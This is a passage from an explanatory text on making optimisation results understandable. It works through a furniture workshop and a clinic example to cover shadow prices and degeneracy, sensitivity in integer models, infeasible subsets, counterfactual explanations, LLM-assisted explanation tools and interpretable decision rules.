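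The most the owner should pay for an extra hour depends on which costs have already been deducted from the 30 and 40. Perry and Crellin (1982), in *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, object to the usual definition of a shadow price as the most one should pay for another unit, because the price already takes variable costs into account. If the workshop has deducted wages of 12 an hour from its earnings on each product, an extra hour is worth 15 on top of the wage, so the owner could pay up to 27. If wages are a fixed cost that the model leaves out, the owner should pay at most 15.

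### A proof that no plan earns more than 900

Multiply the labour limit by 15 and the wood limit by 5, then add them:

$$15(c + 2t) + 5(3c + 2t) \;\le\; 15 \times 40 + 5 \times 60.$$

This simplifies to $30c + 40t \le 900$. The left-hand side is what a plan earns, so no plan within the limits can earn more than 900. Making 10 chairs and 15 tables earns exactly 900, so no plan is better. The argument covers every possible plan, including those the solver never evaluated, and anyone can check it without trusting the solver or knowing how it works.

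Other multipliers also give valid ceilings, as long as they are not negative and they value the materials in each product at no less than its earnings. Pricing labour at 30 and wood at 0 shows that no plan can earn more than 1,200, which is true but not very informative. Finding the lowest such ceiling is itself a linear programme, called the dual:

$$\min\; 40y_L + 60y_W \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_L + 3y_W \ge 30,\quad 2y_L + 2y_W \ge 40,\quad y_L,\,y_W \ge 0.$$

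The strong duality theorem guarantees that if a linear programme has a best plan, the lowest upper limit that shadow prices can set on the value of any plan equals the value of the best one. The shadow prices that set this limit therefore always supply a proof that no plan is better. If the aim is to minimise cost, they give a lower limit on the cost of any plan.

The 900 is exact for the model as written, but the proof doesn't show that only one plan earns it. If a chair earned 20, the workshop would earn 800 from 10 chairs and 15 tables, from 20 tables, or from any mixture of those two plans. A solver may return just one of these plans, and the only explanation for that choice would be that the plan earns as much as any other.

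A computer can verify a proof with a million prices in moments, but the proof may not help anyone understand the plan, because no planner will read that many. Lumbreras and Ciller say shadow prices give only limited insight into which resources are valuable and how constraints affect the result.

### How far the prices and the plan hold

As the workshop gets more labour, it replaces chairs with tables. At 60 hours it makes 30 tables and no chairs, and the tables use all the wood, so another hour adds nothing. If labour falls, the workshop makes more chairs and fewer tables, and at 20 hours it makes only chairs. Below that it has wood left over, and each lost hour means one fewer chair.

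| Hours available | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 30 |
| From 20 up to 60 | 15 |
| 60 or more | 0 |

The price of 15 therefore holds from 20 to 60 hours, and the wood price of 5 holds from 40 to 120 planks. *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming* (Ho, 2000) gives the general result that, as a resource grows, the best value follows straight segments, each no steeper than the one before. A shadow price can so overstate, but not understate, the value of a large expansion. An owner who multiplies 15 by 30 hours of overtime expects 450, but the gain is 300 because the last ten hours add nothing. *Shadow Prices* (1990) describes such misreadings by managers who build their own models and reports that they can lead to expensive mistakes, "especially unwarranted capital investments".

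Most solvers also compute a range for each objective coefficient, a calculation known as ranging. If nothing else changes, the plan of 10 chairs and 15 tables stays optimal while a chair earns between 20 and 60, and the range for a table is the same. These ranges are easy to confuse with the ranges for hours and planks. Raising a chair's earnings to 35 changes the prices to 12.5 for labour and 7.5 for wood but not the plan, whereas raising the hours to 41 changes the plan but not the prices.

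Each range also assumes that only one number changes. If a chair earns 22 and a table earns 50, both figures are inside their ranges, but making 20 tables now earns 1,000, while the old plan earns 970. *The Tolerance Approach to Sensitivity Analysis in Linear Programming* finds one percentage by which all the chosen numbers can be wrong at once without changing the optimal plan. For the workshop's earnings it is 20%, so the plan stays optimal for any combination in which a chair earns between 24 and 36 and a table earns between 32 and 48.

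A range doesn't show what happens beyond its ends, which matters if the current value is close to one of them. Dimény and Koltai (2020), in *Supporting Operations Management Decisions with LP Parametric Analyses Using AIMMS*, built three small models in which one limit has the same shadow price, 1.04, and the same range. The limit is currently 14.5, and the range ends at 15. Just above 15, the price falls to 1.00 in one model and to 0.43 in another, and the third model has no possible plan. If 14.5 is a forecast, a manager would want to know which of these applies. Dimény and Koltai recommend plotting the best objective value over every value the limit can take, as the table of hours does for the workshop.

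### When a gained hour and a lost hour have different values

Suppose the owner adds a limit of 10 chairs. The best plan already has 10 chairs, so it doesn't change and still earns 900. With one more hour, the workshop makes 9.5 chairs and 15.75 tables, as before, and gains 15. With one hour fewer, it would make 10.5 chairs if there were no limit. Instead it makes 10 chairs and 14.5 tables, which earn 880, so the lost hour costs 20.

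Labour now has two values, but the solver's output has room for only one. The dual has many best solutions, including these:

| Price of an hour | Price of a plank | Price of raising the chair limit by one | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 0 | 900 |
| 17.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 900 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 900 |

Every row proves that no plan earns more than 900, and a solver may return any of these rows. If it returns the row that values an hour at 20, the owner may pay 18 for an extra hour that adds only 15. If it returns the row that values an hour at 15, the owner may sell an hour for 18 and lose 20 in earnings.

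This situation, called degeneracy, arises here because three limits meet at a corner that two would determine. Ho reports that real problems are often degenerate. He distinguishes the buying price, the value of one more unit, from the selling price, the loss from one unit fewer. For a problem like the workshop's, the buying price is the smallest price across all the best solutions of the dual, and the selling price is the largest.

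Ho also shows how to spot the problem in ordinary solver output. The reported price is the true buying price if the range extends above the current limit, and the true selling price if it extends below. With the chair limit in place, a solver that returns 15 for labour gives a range of 40 to 60 hours, while one that returns 20 gives a range of 10 to 40. The workshop has 40 hours, so 15 is only the buying price and 20 is only the selling price.

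In Ho's example, a cost-minimising model with three requirements, the solver LINDO gave the first requirement a price of zero. When Ho raised that requirement by 0.1, the cost rose by 1.8, or 18 per unit. Someone relying on the zero would have expected no increase in cost. Dimény and Koltai found the same kind of error in a six-month production plan, after changing one month's demand to make the model degenerate. The commercial solver CPLEX gave a price for the first month's demand that applied only if demand fell.

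Koltai and Tatay wrote in *A practical approach to sensitivity analysis in linear programming under degeneracy* (2011) that most software still gave misleading sensitivity information when the best solution was degenerate. The solvers describe one solution of the dual correctly, but a manager who asks what an hour is worth needs to know about all of them. Ho's remedy is to change the limit slightly in each direction and solve again, which takes little computation for a linear programme.

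### Models with whole numbers

If the workshop can sell only finished furniture, it can't make 9.5 chairs. Without the limit of 10 chairs, the best plans in whole pieces are:

| Hours | Best plan | Earnings | Gain from the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 9 chairs and 15 tables | 870 | |
| 40 | 10 chairs and 15 tables | 900 | 30 |
| 41 | 9 chairs and 16 tables | 910 | 10 |
| 42 | 8 chairs and 17 tables | 920 | 10 |
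| 43 | 7 chairs and 18 tables | 930 | 10 |
| 44 | 8 chairs and 18 tables | 960 | 30 |

No single price predicts the gain from the next hour, but the linear programme's prices still give valid ceilings on earnings, because the programme allows every whole-number plan. For 41 hours, the ceiling is 15 × 41 + 5 × 60 = 915. Every whole-number plan earns a multiple of 10, so none can earn more than 910. A solver can use such ceilings to prove that a whole-number plan is optimal, although a large model may need separate ceilings for thousands of groups of plans.

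Loosening a limit can improve a plan even when the plan doesn't reach that limit, which never happens in a linear programme. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) gives a model that assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest cost. The best plan costs 43. It uses only 3 of line A's 6 units of capacity, but raising the capacity to 7 lowers the cost to 41. This is because a task on another line would cost less on line A but needs 4 units there, and only 3 are spare.

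pyoptexplain is Fellahi's software library for questioning a model after a solver has solved it. As part of his study, he asked several programs for the shadow prices of an integer model, one that requires whole numbers. Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP raised an error. The modelling languages cvxpy and Pyomo, which people use to write models and pass them to solvers, returned no value. The open-source solver HiGHS returned 0.0. A user could easily take that to mean that extra capacity has no value, which is false for line A.

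Fellahi also ran AFIRO, a standard linear programming test problem with 27 constraints and 32 variables, on HiGHS, Gurobi and CPLEX. All three found the same best value, −464.7531, but they gave the constraints different dual values because the problem is degenerate. HiGHS and Gurobi gave a dual value of 2.27 to two constraints that CPLEX set at zero, while CPLEX gave 2.27 to a different constraint. On other constraints, HiGHS and CPLEX agreed and Gurobi differed. An analyst who switched solvers could therefore give a manager a different list of constraints worth relaxing, even though the model was the same.

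The study shows that such disagreements happen, but not how often. Fellahi was testing his own library, and the conflicting shadow prices come from one small problem. His library handles these conflicts by reporting a price only when the type of model and the solver both support it. It also withholds a price when a modelling language has translated one limit into several and there is no known way to combine their prices.

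Gurobi's support page *Why can't I get the Pi values for a MIP problem* explains that the error occurs because shadow prices are "not well-defined" in models with whole-number variables. The page describes a workaround but calls it problematic: fix those variables at their best values, then calculate shadow prices for the remaining model's limits. In the workshop, this would fix 10 chairs and 15 tables, leaving nothing to adjust, so an extra hour would appear to add nothing when it actually adds 10.

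Another way to estimate the effect of changing a limit is to drop the whole-number requirement and use the dual values of the resulting linear programme. In Fellahi's assignment model, this values a unit of line A's capacity at 0.5, but the next unit saves 2. The reliable method is to change the limit and solve again, though a large integer model may take many minutes each time.

Deza, Badilla and Dey (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees*, offer a quicker answer, a guaranteed bound, by reusing old prices on new data. Suppose a chair's earnings rise to 35. The old prices value its labour and wood at 30, which is 5 too little. The wood allows at most 20 chairs, so the workshop can't earn more than 900 + 20 × 5 = 1,000. This bound is valid but loose, since the true best is 950. For an integer model, they save the groups of plans that branch and bound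 created during the original solve and calculate a new bound for each group.

The method was tested on four kinds of problem, including power station scheduling. After a change to one number, the bound was typically within a small fraction of a percent of the true best value. The method was about 2,000 to 240,000 times faster than Gurobi at finding a bound of the same quality. A planner can use the bound to rule out a change that couldn't save enough money, but finding the new plan still requires solving the model again.

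### Finding the limits that clash

Sometimes no plan meets all the limits. Suppose the workshop promises customers 5 chairs and 18 tables this week, and the limit of 10 chairs applies. A solver will report that the model is infeasible, which doesn't help the owner decide what to change. An irreducible infeasible subset is more useful. It is a set of limits that no plan can meet together, but removing any one of them makes it possible to meet the rest.

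One way to find such a subset is to remove each limit in turn and check whether the remaining limits still clash. If they do, the removed limit stays out. If they don't, it goes back in. In the workshop, the wood limit and the limit on chairs both stay out, which leaves three:

- labour is at most 40 hours;
- the workshop makes at least 5 chairs;
- the workshop makes at least 18 tables.

The orders need 5 + 2 × 18 = 41 hours, but the workshop has only 40. This is a complete proof that the orders are impossible, and the owner can follow it without knowing any optimisation. It also shows that buying more wood wouldn't help. In a model with thousands of limits, narrowing the search to three can save days of work. Fellahi credits Chinneck and Dravnieks with formalising the problem in 1991, and Gurobi and CPLEX both have tools for it.

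The subset doesn't show which limit to relax. A customer may accept 17 tables, or a worker may agree to stay an hour longer, but the model has no information about which is easier to arrange. There may also be more than one clash. If the owner drops the limit on chairs and the orders are for 12 chairs and 15 tables, the work needs 42 hours and 66 planks. The software may return only the clash over labour. After arranging two hours of overtime, the owner would find that the model still has no plan, because the workshop is 6 planks short.

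### Goals, data and missing limits

All of these calculations take the written model as given. Suppose the owner instead wants to make as many pieces of furniture as possible, whatever they earn. The best plan is still 10 chairs and 15 tables, but an hour and a plank are now each worth a quarter of a piece, whereas under the original goal an hour was worth three times as much as a plank. The proofs are equally valid for both goals, so the owner can't use them to choose between the goals.

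The data may be wrong too. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* notes that the numbers in practical models are often rough approximations of quantities that are hard to estimate. If a chair actually takes an hour and a quarter, the plan needs 42.5 hours and the workshop can't carry it out. The ranges for earnings and capacities would not reveal this, because they assume that the hours per chair are correct. An analyst can enter a different figure and solve again, but would first need a reason to doubt the original.

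Modellers also leave limits out, sometimes deliberately. Jensen and Bard say it may be expedient to omit some constraints at the start to keep a model tractable. Suppose the workshop's van can carry only 12 tables a week and nobody wrote this down. Still, no plan can earn more than 900, since an extra limit can only rule plans out. But the workshop can't deliver 15 tables. The best it can do is 12 chairs and 12 tables, which earn 840 and take 36 hours. Labour is no longer scarce, so its true price is 0. An owner who had paid for overtime because the model valued an hour at 15 would have bought hours the workshop couldn't use.

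## Answering "why not another plan?" for an optimal solution

The workshop's owner can look up what another hour of labour is worth, but people affected by a plan often want to know why a different one wasn't chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who asks why she can't have an earlier surgery date, and officials who ask why another region got a relief depot and theirs didn't.

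Showing a nurse the model wouldn't answer the question, because the nurse still couldn't follow how the solver got from the model's numbers to the plan. *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2026) points out that researchers accept that a neural network is a black box, although it basically multiplies matrices, but don't say the same of a huge number of simplex steps or an exponentially large branch-and-bound tree.

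### One clinic and two districts

Suppose a health service can build only one clinic, and each person without a clinic in their own district adds 1 to the total penalty.

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of building here | 50 | 40 |
| Total cost if the clinic is here | 50 + 80 = 130 | 40 + 100 = 140 |

The clinic goes to district 1, and a resident of district 2 asks why. The quickest way to answer is to force the clinic into district 2 and solve again, which shows that the plan she prefers would cost 10 more. Kurtz and colleagues recommend this what-if analysis alongside counterfactuals because it usually takes much less computation. But the analysis doesn't show what would have to change for her district to get the clinic.

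A counterfactual explanation of a plan does. It is a change to the model's numbers, preferably a small one, after which the best plan has the property that someone asked for. To define it exactly, write the model as minimising $c^\top x$ over plans $x \in X$ that satisfy $Ax \ge b$. Someone has to specify which of the numbers $c$, $A$ and $b$ may change and by how much, and which plans count as granting the wish. Call the set of those plans $D$. The changed numbers are a weak or a strong counterfactual if

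$$\text{weak:}\;\; \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x \in X,\; Ax \ge b} c^\top x \,\cap\, D \neq \emptyset, \qquad \text{strong:}\;\; \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x \in X,\; Ax \ge b} c^\top x \,\subseteq\, D.$$

The arg min is the set of all optimal plans. A weak counterfactual requires at least one of them to have the desired property, and a strong one requires all of them to have it.

With ten more people in district 2, a clinic in either district costs 140. This is a weak counterfactual. It doesn't guarantee the resident a clinic, because the solver may return either plan. With an eleventh person, a clinic in district 1 costs 141 and district 2 becomes the only best site, which makes the counterfactual strong. People come in whole numbers, so 11 is the smallest increase that gives a strong counterfactual. For a quantity like money, there may be no smallest one. Cutting the building cost in district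 2 by any amount over 10 is enough, but cutting it by exactly 10 only produces a tie.

Kurtz and colleagues introduce a third type, the relative counterfactual, in which the new plan doesn't have to be the best, only feasible and within a fixed cost target. Suppose the target is 130, the cost of the current plan. Lowering the building cost in district 2 to 30 would bring the cost of the plan with a clinic there down to 130. No increase in the district's population would help, because it would make the current plan more expensive but leave the cost of the district 2 plan at 140.

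A relative counterfactual can also leave the decision unchanged. If each person without a clinic cost 0.9 instead of 1, a clinic in district 2 would cost 130 and meet the target. A clinic in district 1 would then cost 122, so the health service would still build there. An official could truthfully tell a resident of district 2 that a clinic there would have met the target with these numbers, but the resident shouldn't take that to mean it would have been built.

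As with a refused loan, several counterfactuals are usually correct. The clinic decision also becomes a tie if district 1 has ten fewer people, or if building in district 2 costs 10 less. In absolute terms, each of these changes is the same size as adding ten people to district 2. In percentage terms, the smallest is the 10% fall in district 1's population, but that is no help to someone who lives in district 2. She might be able to lower the building cost, for example by finding the health service a cheaper plot of land.

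The choice of which numbers may change affects whether the person asking can act on the answer. Kurtz and colleagues describe a model that the World Food Programme uses to choose foods that meet nutritional needs at the lowest cost. A supplier with too much wheat in stock could ask what is the smallest change in its own prices that would make the programme buy a certain amount. Only that supplier's prices would be allowed to change, so it could act on the answer. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that the parties to a plan could also use counterfactuals to negotiate.

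### Finding the smallest change

A fairly simple way to check a proposed weak counterfactual is to solve the model twice with the changed numbers, once as it stands and once with the desired property added as a constraint. If both runs give the same optimal value, some optimal plan has that property. A strong counterfactual needs a third run to confirm that every plan without the property is worse. These checks don't show that the change is the smallest possible one.

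Finding the smallest change is much harder, because the new numbers must make every rival plan either break a limit or be no better than the desired one. Changing the numbers to suit one plan may also allow a new rival. Even for linear programmes, weak and strong counterfactuals appear to be intractable in general. *Computing Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Lefebvre and Schmidt, 2024) offers a faster heuristic for finding weak ones, but the change it finds may not be the smallest. Relative counterfactuals avoid the comparison with rivals, and Kurtz and colleagues could compute them for standard linear test problems in about the time needed to solve the original problem.

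For models with whole-number variables, Engelhardt and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a weak or strong counterfactual exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This roughly means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even for someone who could solve any ordinary integer problem instantly. The result holds even when every variable is yes-or-no and only one constraint can change. Their proof uses a game in which one player removes a few items and the other fills a knapsack as well as possible with the rest. The first player needs a removal that works against every possible packing, much as a counterfactual has to work against every rival plan. Their exact methods handle knapsack problems with up to 40 items within a few hours.

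Goerigk and colleagues developed a faster heuristic. It tries random changes to the numbers, widening the range until at least one is a counterfactual. It labels each attempt by solving the model twice, as above, then trains a small decision tree to separate the successes from the failures. Each split in the tree tests whether a particular plan would satisfy the limits under the changed numbers. The researchers chose these tests because they proved that, under mild conditions, the nearest counterfactual lies on a boundary where some plan only just satisfies a limit or two plans tie. The heuristic then finds the point nearest the original numbers in each promising branch and moves it closer to them for as long as it remains a counterfactual.

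The tree is a surrogate, but it has a safer role here than the surrogates that imitate a bank's network. It only suggests where to look, and the program checks each suggestion against the real model, to within a small numerical tolerance. If the tree is wrong, the resident may get a larger change than necessary or no answer, but should rarely get an invalid one.

Goerigk and colleagues compared the heuristic with the exact method on 159 knapsack questions, in which the weights and the required total could change by up to 5%. The heuristic's counterfactuals had a median distance of 37 from the original numbers, against 36 for the exact method. The heuristic took a median of 21 seconds, and the exact method took 989. Random changes alone took about 10 seconds but had a median distance of 77, so the tree and the later refinements roughly halved the distance.

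These medians cover only the 125 questions that both approaches answered. Of the other 34, the exact method alone found a counterfactual for 13 and the heuristics alone for 2. For the remaining 19, nobody knows whether one exists. The heuristics therefore failed on 13 of the 138 questions that the exact method answered, about 9%, and the 2.78% excludes these failures. The heuristic also had an advantage because it could use fractional values, while the exact method could use only whole numbers. The gap also varied between questions, and Goerigk and colleagues report that the relative gap grew when the exact method's counterfactual was far from the original numbers.

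They also tried questions closer to the clinic example, with 50 customers and 16 to 50 possible sites, asking what would have to change for a randomly chosen site to open or close. The heuristics found counterfactuals for 41 of the 50 questions about opening a site, but demands and capacities could change by up to 100%. No exact method can handle problems of this size, so we can't tell how much smaller the changes could have been. On these questions, a simpler version with an ordinary decision tree did slightly better and was much faster. The heuristics can't prove that no counterfactual exists, so when they find none, the resident can't conclude that no change would have helped.

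### Forcing in the wish and finding what clashes

Another way to answer "why not?" is to keep the model's numbers fixed and show which constraints rule out the requested change. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, X-MILP, that does this with irreducible infeasible subsets, the minimal sets of conflicting constraints that also explain why a model has no feasible plan. X-MILP adds the requested change to the model as a constraint and requires the total to be at least as good as the current best. If the change would make the plan worse, no plan can satisfy all the constraints, and the software looks for a minimal set that conflicts.

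For the resident of district 2, the clash has three parts:

- the clinic is in district 2;
- there is only one clinic;
- the total cost is at most 130.

A single clinic in district 2 costs 140, so the three can't all hold. The second part provides information that the counterfactuals did not. If the health service could build two clinics, they would cost 90 to build and everyone would be served, which is much cheaper than 130. The resident would do better to question the limit of one clinic than the population figures.

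There may be no clash. With ten more people in district 2, the best total is 140, and a clinic in district 2 also achieves it. The answer is then that her plan is just as good and the solver happened to return the other one. Kurtz and colleagues recommend explaining such a choice by secondary criteria that aren't in the model.

A clash in a large model can involve so many limits that a bare list would be hard to follow. X-MILP uses templates to turn each limit into a sentence, and draws a line between any two that share a variable. In one example, a project has 30 activities and takes 43 units of time, and a user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. The answer combines statements such as that one activity must finish before another starts, or that a resource is scarce at a certain time. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that the resulting graph is always connected. If it had two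 parts with no variable in common, each part could be satisfied separately, so both could be satisfied together and there would be no clash. An expert still has to write the templates, and the rules for translating questions, for each type of problem.

Lera-Leri and colleagues timed explanations for eight types of question about each of 1,440 scheduling problems. The median explanation took 3.3 seconds to compute, while the median problem took 31.2 seconds to solve, and more than three quarters of the explanations took less than a minute. Explanation times were less predictable for auction problems, in which the model picks the combination of bids that earns the most. For one kind of medium-sized auction, an explanation took 550 seconds on average, 20 times as long as solving the auction. The researchers also compared the clashes that the solver CPLEX finds with the smallest possible ones.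 The sizes matched in about 70% of cases, and finding the smallest took on average 40,000 times as long, so they recommend using whatever CPLEX returns.

None of these tests involved people, so the claim that a graph is easier to understand than a list remains an assumption. X-MILP is also designed to leave out how much worse the user's plan would be, on the grounds that people prefer reasons to numerical comparisons. That may suit someone who only wants a justification, but a health minister considering overruling the model would want to know that their plan would be worse by 10, which the what-if analysis shows.

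### Local surrogates that respect the limits

A planner may ask more broadly which numbers the plan depends on most. One could apply LIME to the solver by repeatedly making small changes to the model's numbers, solving each version and fitting a straight-line formula to each part of the result. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, show that fitting these formulas separately can give a plan that breaks the model's constraints. In their example, two products each earn 1 per unit. Each unit of the first uses 4 units of a material and each unit of the second uses $a$, where $a$ is about 4.1, and 10 units of the material are available. Separate fits to a small sample give $0.11a$ for the quantity of the first product and $0.59a$ for the second. At $a = 4.1$, that plan needs 11.7 units of material, 17% more than is available.

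Their method, CLEMO, fits all the formulas together and adds two penalties to the usual error:

$$\min_g \sum_i w_i \Big( \|g(\theta_i) - h(\theta_i)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \big(g_f(\theta_i) - f(g_x(\theta_i);\theta_i)\big)^2 + \lambda_2\, \delta\big(g_x(\theta_i), X(\theta_i)\big) \Big).$$

$\theta_i$ is one altered set of numbers, $h$ gives the solver's objective value and plan for it, and $g$ gives the surrogate's predictions of that value and plan, $g_f$ and $g_x$. The weights $w_i$ give more weight to small alterations, as in LIME. The first penalty applies if the predicted objective value differs from what the predicted plan would earn or cost. The second applies if the predicted plan breaks the limits, and $\delta$ measures by how much. Otto and colleagues use penalties instead of strict requirements because there may be no set of simple formulas that satisfies every condition.

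On 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each, CLEMO cut the mismatch in the objective by more than half compared with separate fits, and the violation of the weight limit by more than 99%. The prediction error rose by 10 to 12% according to the paper's results table, but by roughly 20% according to its text. On a delivery problem with 16 customers and four vehicles, the two kinds of incoherence fell by only about 5% and 3%. A heuristic produced the routes, and CLEMO can explain heuristics too because it uses only their results. Its formulas showed that the total cost depended mainly on the distances to customers far from the depot, which a dispatcher could probably have guessed.

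CLEMO prevents a planner from receiving numbers that contradict each other, but coherent numbers can still be unfaithful, describing a plan that the solver would never choose. In the two-product example, the best plan at $a = 4.1$ is 2.5 units of the first product and none of the second, because the first uses less material. When $a$ falls below 4, the best plan switches entirely to the second product. A straight line can't reproduce that jump, whatever penalties it was fitted with.

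### Asking in ordinary language

All these methods require someone to translate a question into constraints and the result back into words. Goerigk and colleagues cite several recent proposals to use large language models for this, including OptiChat (2026), by Chen and colleagues, and Explainable Operations Research (2025), by Zhang and colleagues. In OptiChat, a user types a question about an existing model, and the language model answers it by writing code or by calling ready-made functions, such as one that diagnoses an infeasible model. Explainable Operations Research focuses on what-if questions. The language model edits the optimisation model, and the solver runs it again. The system then measures how much the edit changed the model, and the language model writes the explanation.

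The solver guarantees only the middle step of such a conversation.

| Step | In the clinic example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | "Why not district 2?" becomes "the clinic is in district 2" | The language model's reading of the question |
| Solve the changed model | The best total is 140 instead of 130 | The solver's proof |
| Write the answer | "District 1 won because it is cheaper to build there" | The language model's wording |

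The last sentence is plausible but false, since building costs 50 in district 1 and 40 in district 2. District 1 won because it has 20 more people, which outweighs the extra 10 in building costs. Both totals in the table are correct, so a resident would not catch the error by checking them.

An error in translation is harder to notice. If the language model adds a clinic in district 2 but drops the limit of one clinic, the solver will correctly report a best total of 90. The resident would then read that granting her wish lowers the total by 40, when it actually raises it by 10. The solver can't detect this error because it has no access to the question she typed.

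Chen and colleagues tested how accurately OptiChat answers a set of questions they built about optimisation models. Zhang and colleagues created a benchmark based on industrial problems and measured whether the edited models were correct and how good the explanations were. Correctness is the firmer measurement, because a tester can compare the solver's result with a known answer. A rating of an explanation may partly reward plausible wording, and neither score measures whether a planner who reads the answer makes a better decision. A system could reduce the risk by displaying the constraint it added and both totals next to its answer, so that the resident can at least see which question the solver answered.

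## Optimisation models that must deliver a simple rule

For problems that recur with changing costs, Goerigk and Hartisch suggest choosing a few plans in advance and a short list of yes-or-no questions that selects one of them. A shift worker who knows the questions can then work out tomorrow's plan without the solver. But on some days none of these plans will be the best possible one, and the resulting loss comes from requiring an interpretable rule.

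### Choosing the plans and the questions together

The framework starts from $N$ scenarios, such as past days, each with its own list of costs $c_j$. Normally a solver would find the cheapest plan for each scenario separately. Goerigk and Hartisch instead look for one function $a$ that turns any list of costs into a plan:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j^\top a(c_j).$$

The family $\mathcal{A}$ contains only functions that the intended users can follow. If it contained every function, the best $a$ would assign each scenario its lowest-cost plan, so any extra cost on these scenarios comes from restricting $\mathcal{A}$. An analyst concerned about bad outcomes can replace the sum with the cost of the worst scenario.

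In the main version, the user answers $Q$ questions, each asking whether one particular cost is above a threshold. There are $K = 2^Q$ possible sets of answers, and each leads to one plan. The solver has to choose four things:

- $x^k$, the plan for the $k$-th set of answers;
- $d_i^q$, which is 1 if question $q$ is about cost $i$ and 0 otherwise;
- $b^q$, the threshold in question $q$;
- $a_j^k$, which is 1 if scenario $j$ leads to plan $k$ and 0 otherwise.

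With $X$ as the set of possible plans, the model is

$$\min \sum_{j}\sum_{k} a_j^k\, c_j^\top x^k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k a_j^k = 1,\quad \sum_i d_i^q = 1,\quad x^k \in X,$$

$$\epsilon - M\,(1 - u_j^q) \;\le\; \sum_i d_i^q c_{ji} - b^q \;\le\; M\,u_j^q, \quad \text{where } u_j^q = \sum_{k \in S_q} a_j^k.$$

The constraints in the top line give each scenario exactly one plan and make each question about exactly one cost. Those in the bottom line ensure that each scenario's plan matches its answers to the questions. $S_q$ contains the plans that a user reaches by answering "yes" to question $q$, so $u_j^q$ is 1 if scenario $j$ leads to one of them and 0 otherwise. $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, and $M$ is so large that one of the two inequalities always has no effect. If scenario $j$ leads to a plan in $S_q$, the scenario's value for the cost in question $q$ must be above the threshold.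 Otherwise, it must be at or below the threshold. Without these constraints, the solver could give each scenario the cheapest of the $K$ plans, and nobody could predict which plan that would be.

Here the solver chooses the tree's labels, which are the plans, at the same time as its questions, whereas an ordinary classification tree learns to reproduce labels already attached to the data. The solver can therefore choose a plan that is slightly more expensive than necessary in several scenarios if a simple question then covers them all.

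### Two of five projects

Goerigk and Hartisch illustrate the model with a company that must carry out two of five projects as cheaply as possible. The costs vary, and the company has ten equally likely scenarios to learn from. With two questions, the framework gives this rule:

| | Project 3 costs more than 6 | Project 3 costs 6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 2 costs more than 5.5** | Projects 1 and 5 | Projects 3 and 5 |
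| **Project 2 costs 5.5 or less** | Projects 2 and 5 | Projects 2 and 3 |

Applied to the ten scenarios, it has these results:

| Scenario | Costs of projects 1 to 5 | Pair under the rule | Cost of that pair | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 8, 6, 4 | 1 and 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 3, 10, 2 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 1, 10, 4 | 3 and 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 7, 1, 7, 3, 7 | 2 and 5 | 8 | 4 |
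| 5 | 2, 9, 8, 10, 3 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 4, 8, 6 | 2 and 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 10, 3, 3, 9, 10 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8, 4, 7, 2, 3 | 2 and 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 10, 4, 2, 10, 5 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8, 9, 5, 6, 1 | 3 and 5 | 6 | 6 |

The columns add up to 63 with the rule and 53 with the cheapest pair in each scenario. If the company had to use the same pair in every scenario, the best choice would be projects 3 and 5, for a total of 93. The rule therefore saves 30 of the 40 that the company could save by adapting perfectly, which is three quarters. It uses four different pairs across the ten scenarios, compared with seven for perfect adaptation.

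The published rule is not quite the cheapest of its form. In scenarios 4 and 8 it selects projects 2 and 5, which cost 8 + 7 = 15, while projects 2 and 4 would cost 4 + 6 = 10. Changing that one entry lowers the total to 58. A reader can find this improvement by hand, which is a fair argument for writing a rule down in a table.

### Finding the questions one at a time

The full model becomes slow as the number of scenarios grows, so Goerigk and Hartisch also give a greedy method, which picks one question at a time. It only needs to consider thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the data. In the example, that leaves at most 45 possible questions.

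Each question is easy to evaluate. Whether project 2 costs more than 5.5 splits the scenarios into two groups of five. In the group where it does, the costs of each project add up to 23, 40, 25, 42 and 14, so the best pair for the whole group is projects 1 and 5, at 37. In the other group, the best pair is projects 2 and 3, at 38. This question therefore lowers the total from 93 to 75. No other single question gives a lower total, although one about project 5 gives the same. The method then keeps the question about project 2 and tries every possible second question in the same way. The best is whether project 3 costs more than 6, which lowers the total to 58.

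The same steps work for harder problems. To find the best plan for a group of scenarios, the analyst adds up their costs and passes the totals to any software that solves the ordinary problem.

The greedy method can miss two questions that are useful only together. To see how much this matters, Goerigk and Hartisch generated routing problems on small artificial road grids with up to 20 scenarios. With four routes, the exact model performed about five percentage points better than the greedy method on the scenarios used to build the rule, and the gap was smaller on new scenarios. At 20 scenarios, the exact model took about 100 times as long as the greedy method.

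### What the cost is measured against

How large the cost of interpretability looks depends on the comparison. Goerigk and Hartisch measure a rule's performance in a scenario as

$$1 - \frac{f - f^{\text{opt}}}{f^{\text{fixed}} - f^{\text{opt}}},$$

where $f$ is the cost under the rule, $f^{\text{opt}}$ is the lowest possible cost, and $f^{\text{fixed}}$ is the cost of the single plan that is best on average. A rule that always finds the best plan gets 100%, and one that is no better than the fixed plan gets 0%. On the totals of the five-project example, the published rule gets 75%.

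Other comparisons make the same rule look better or worse:

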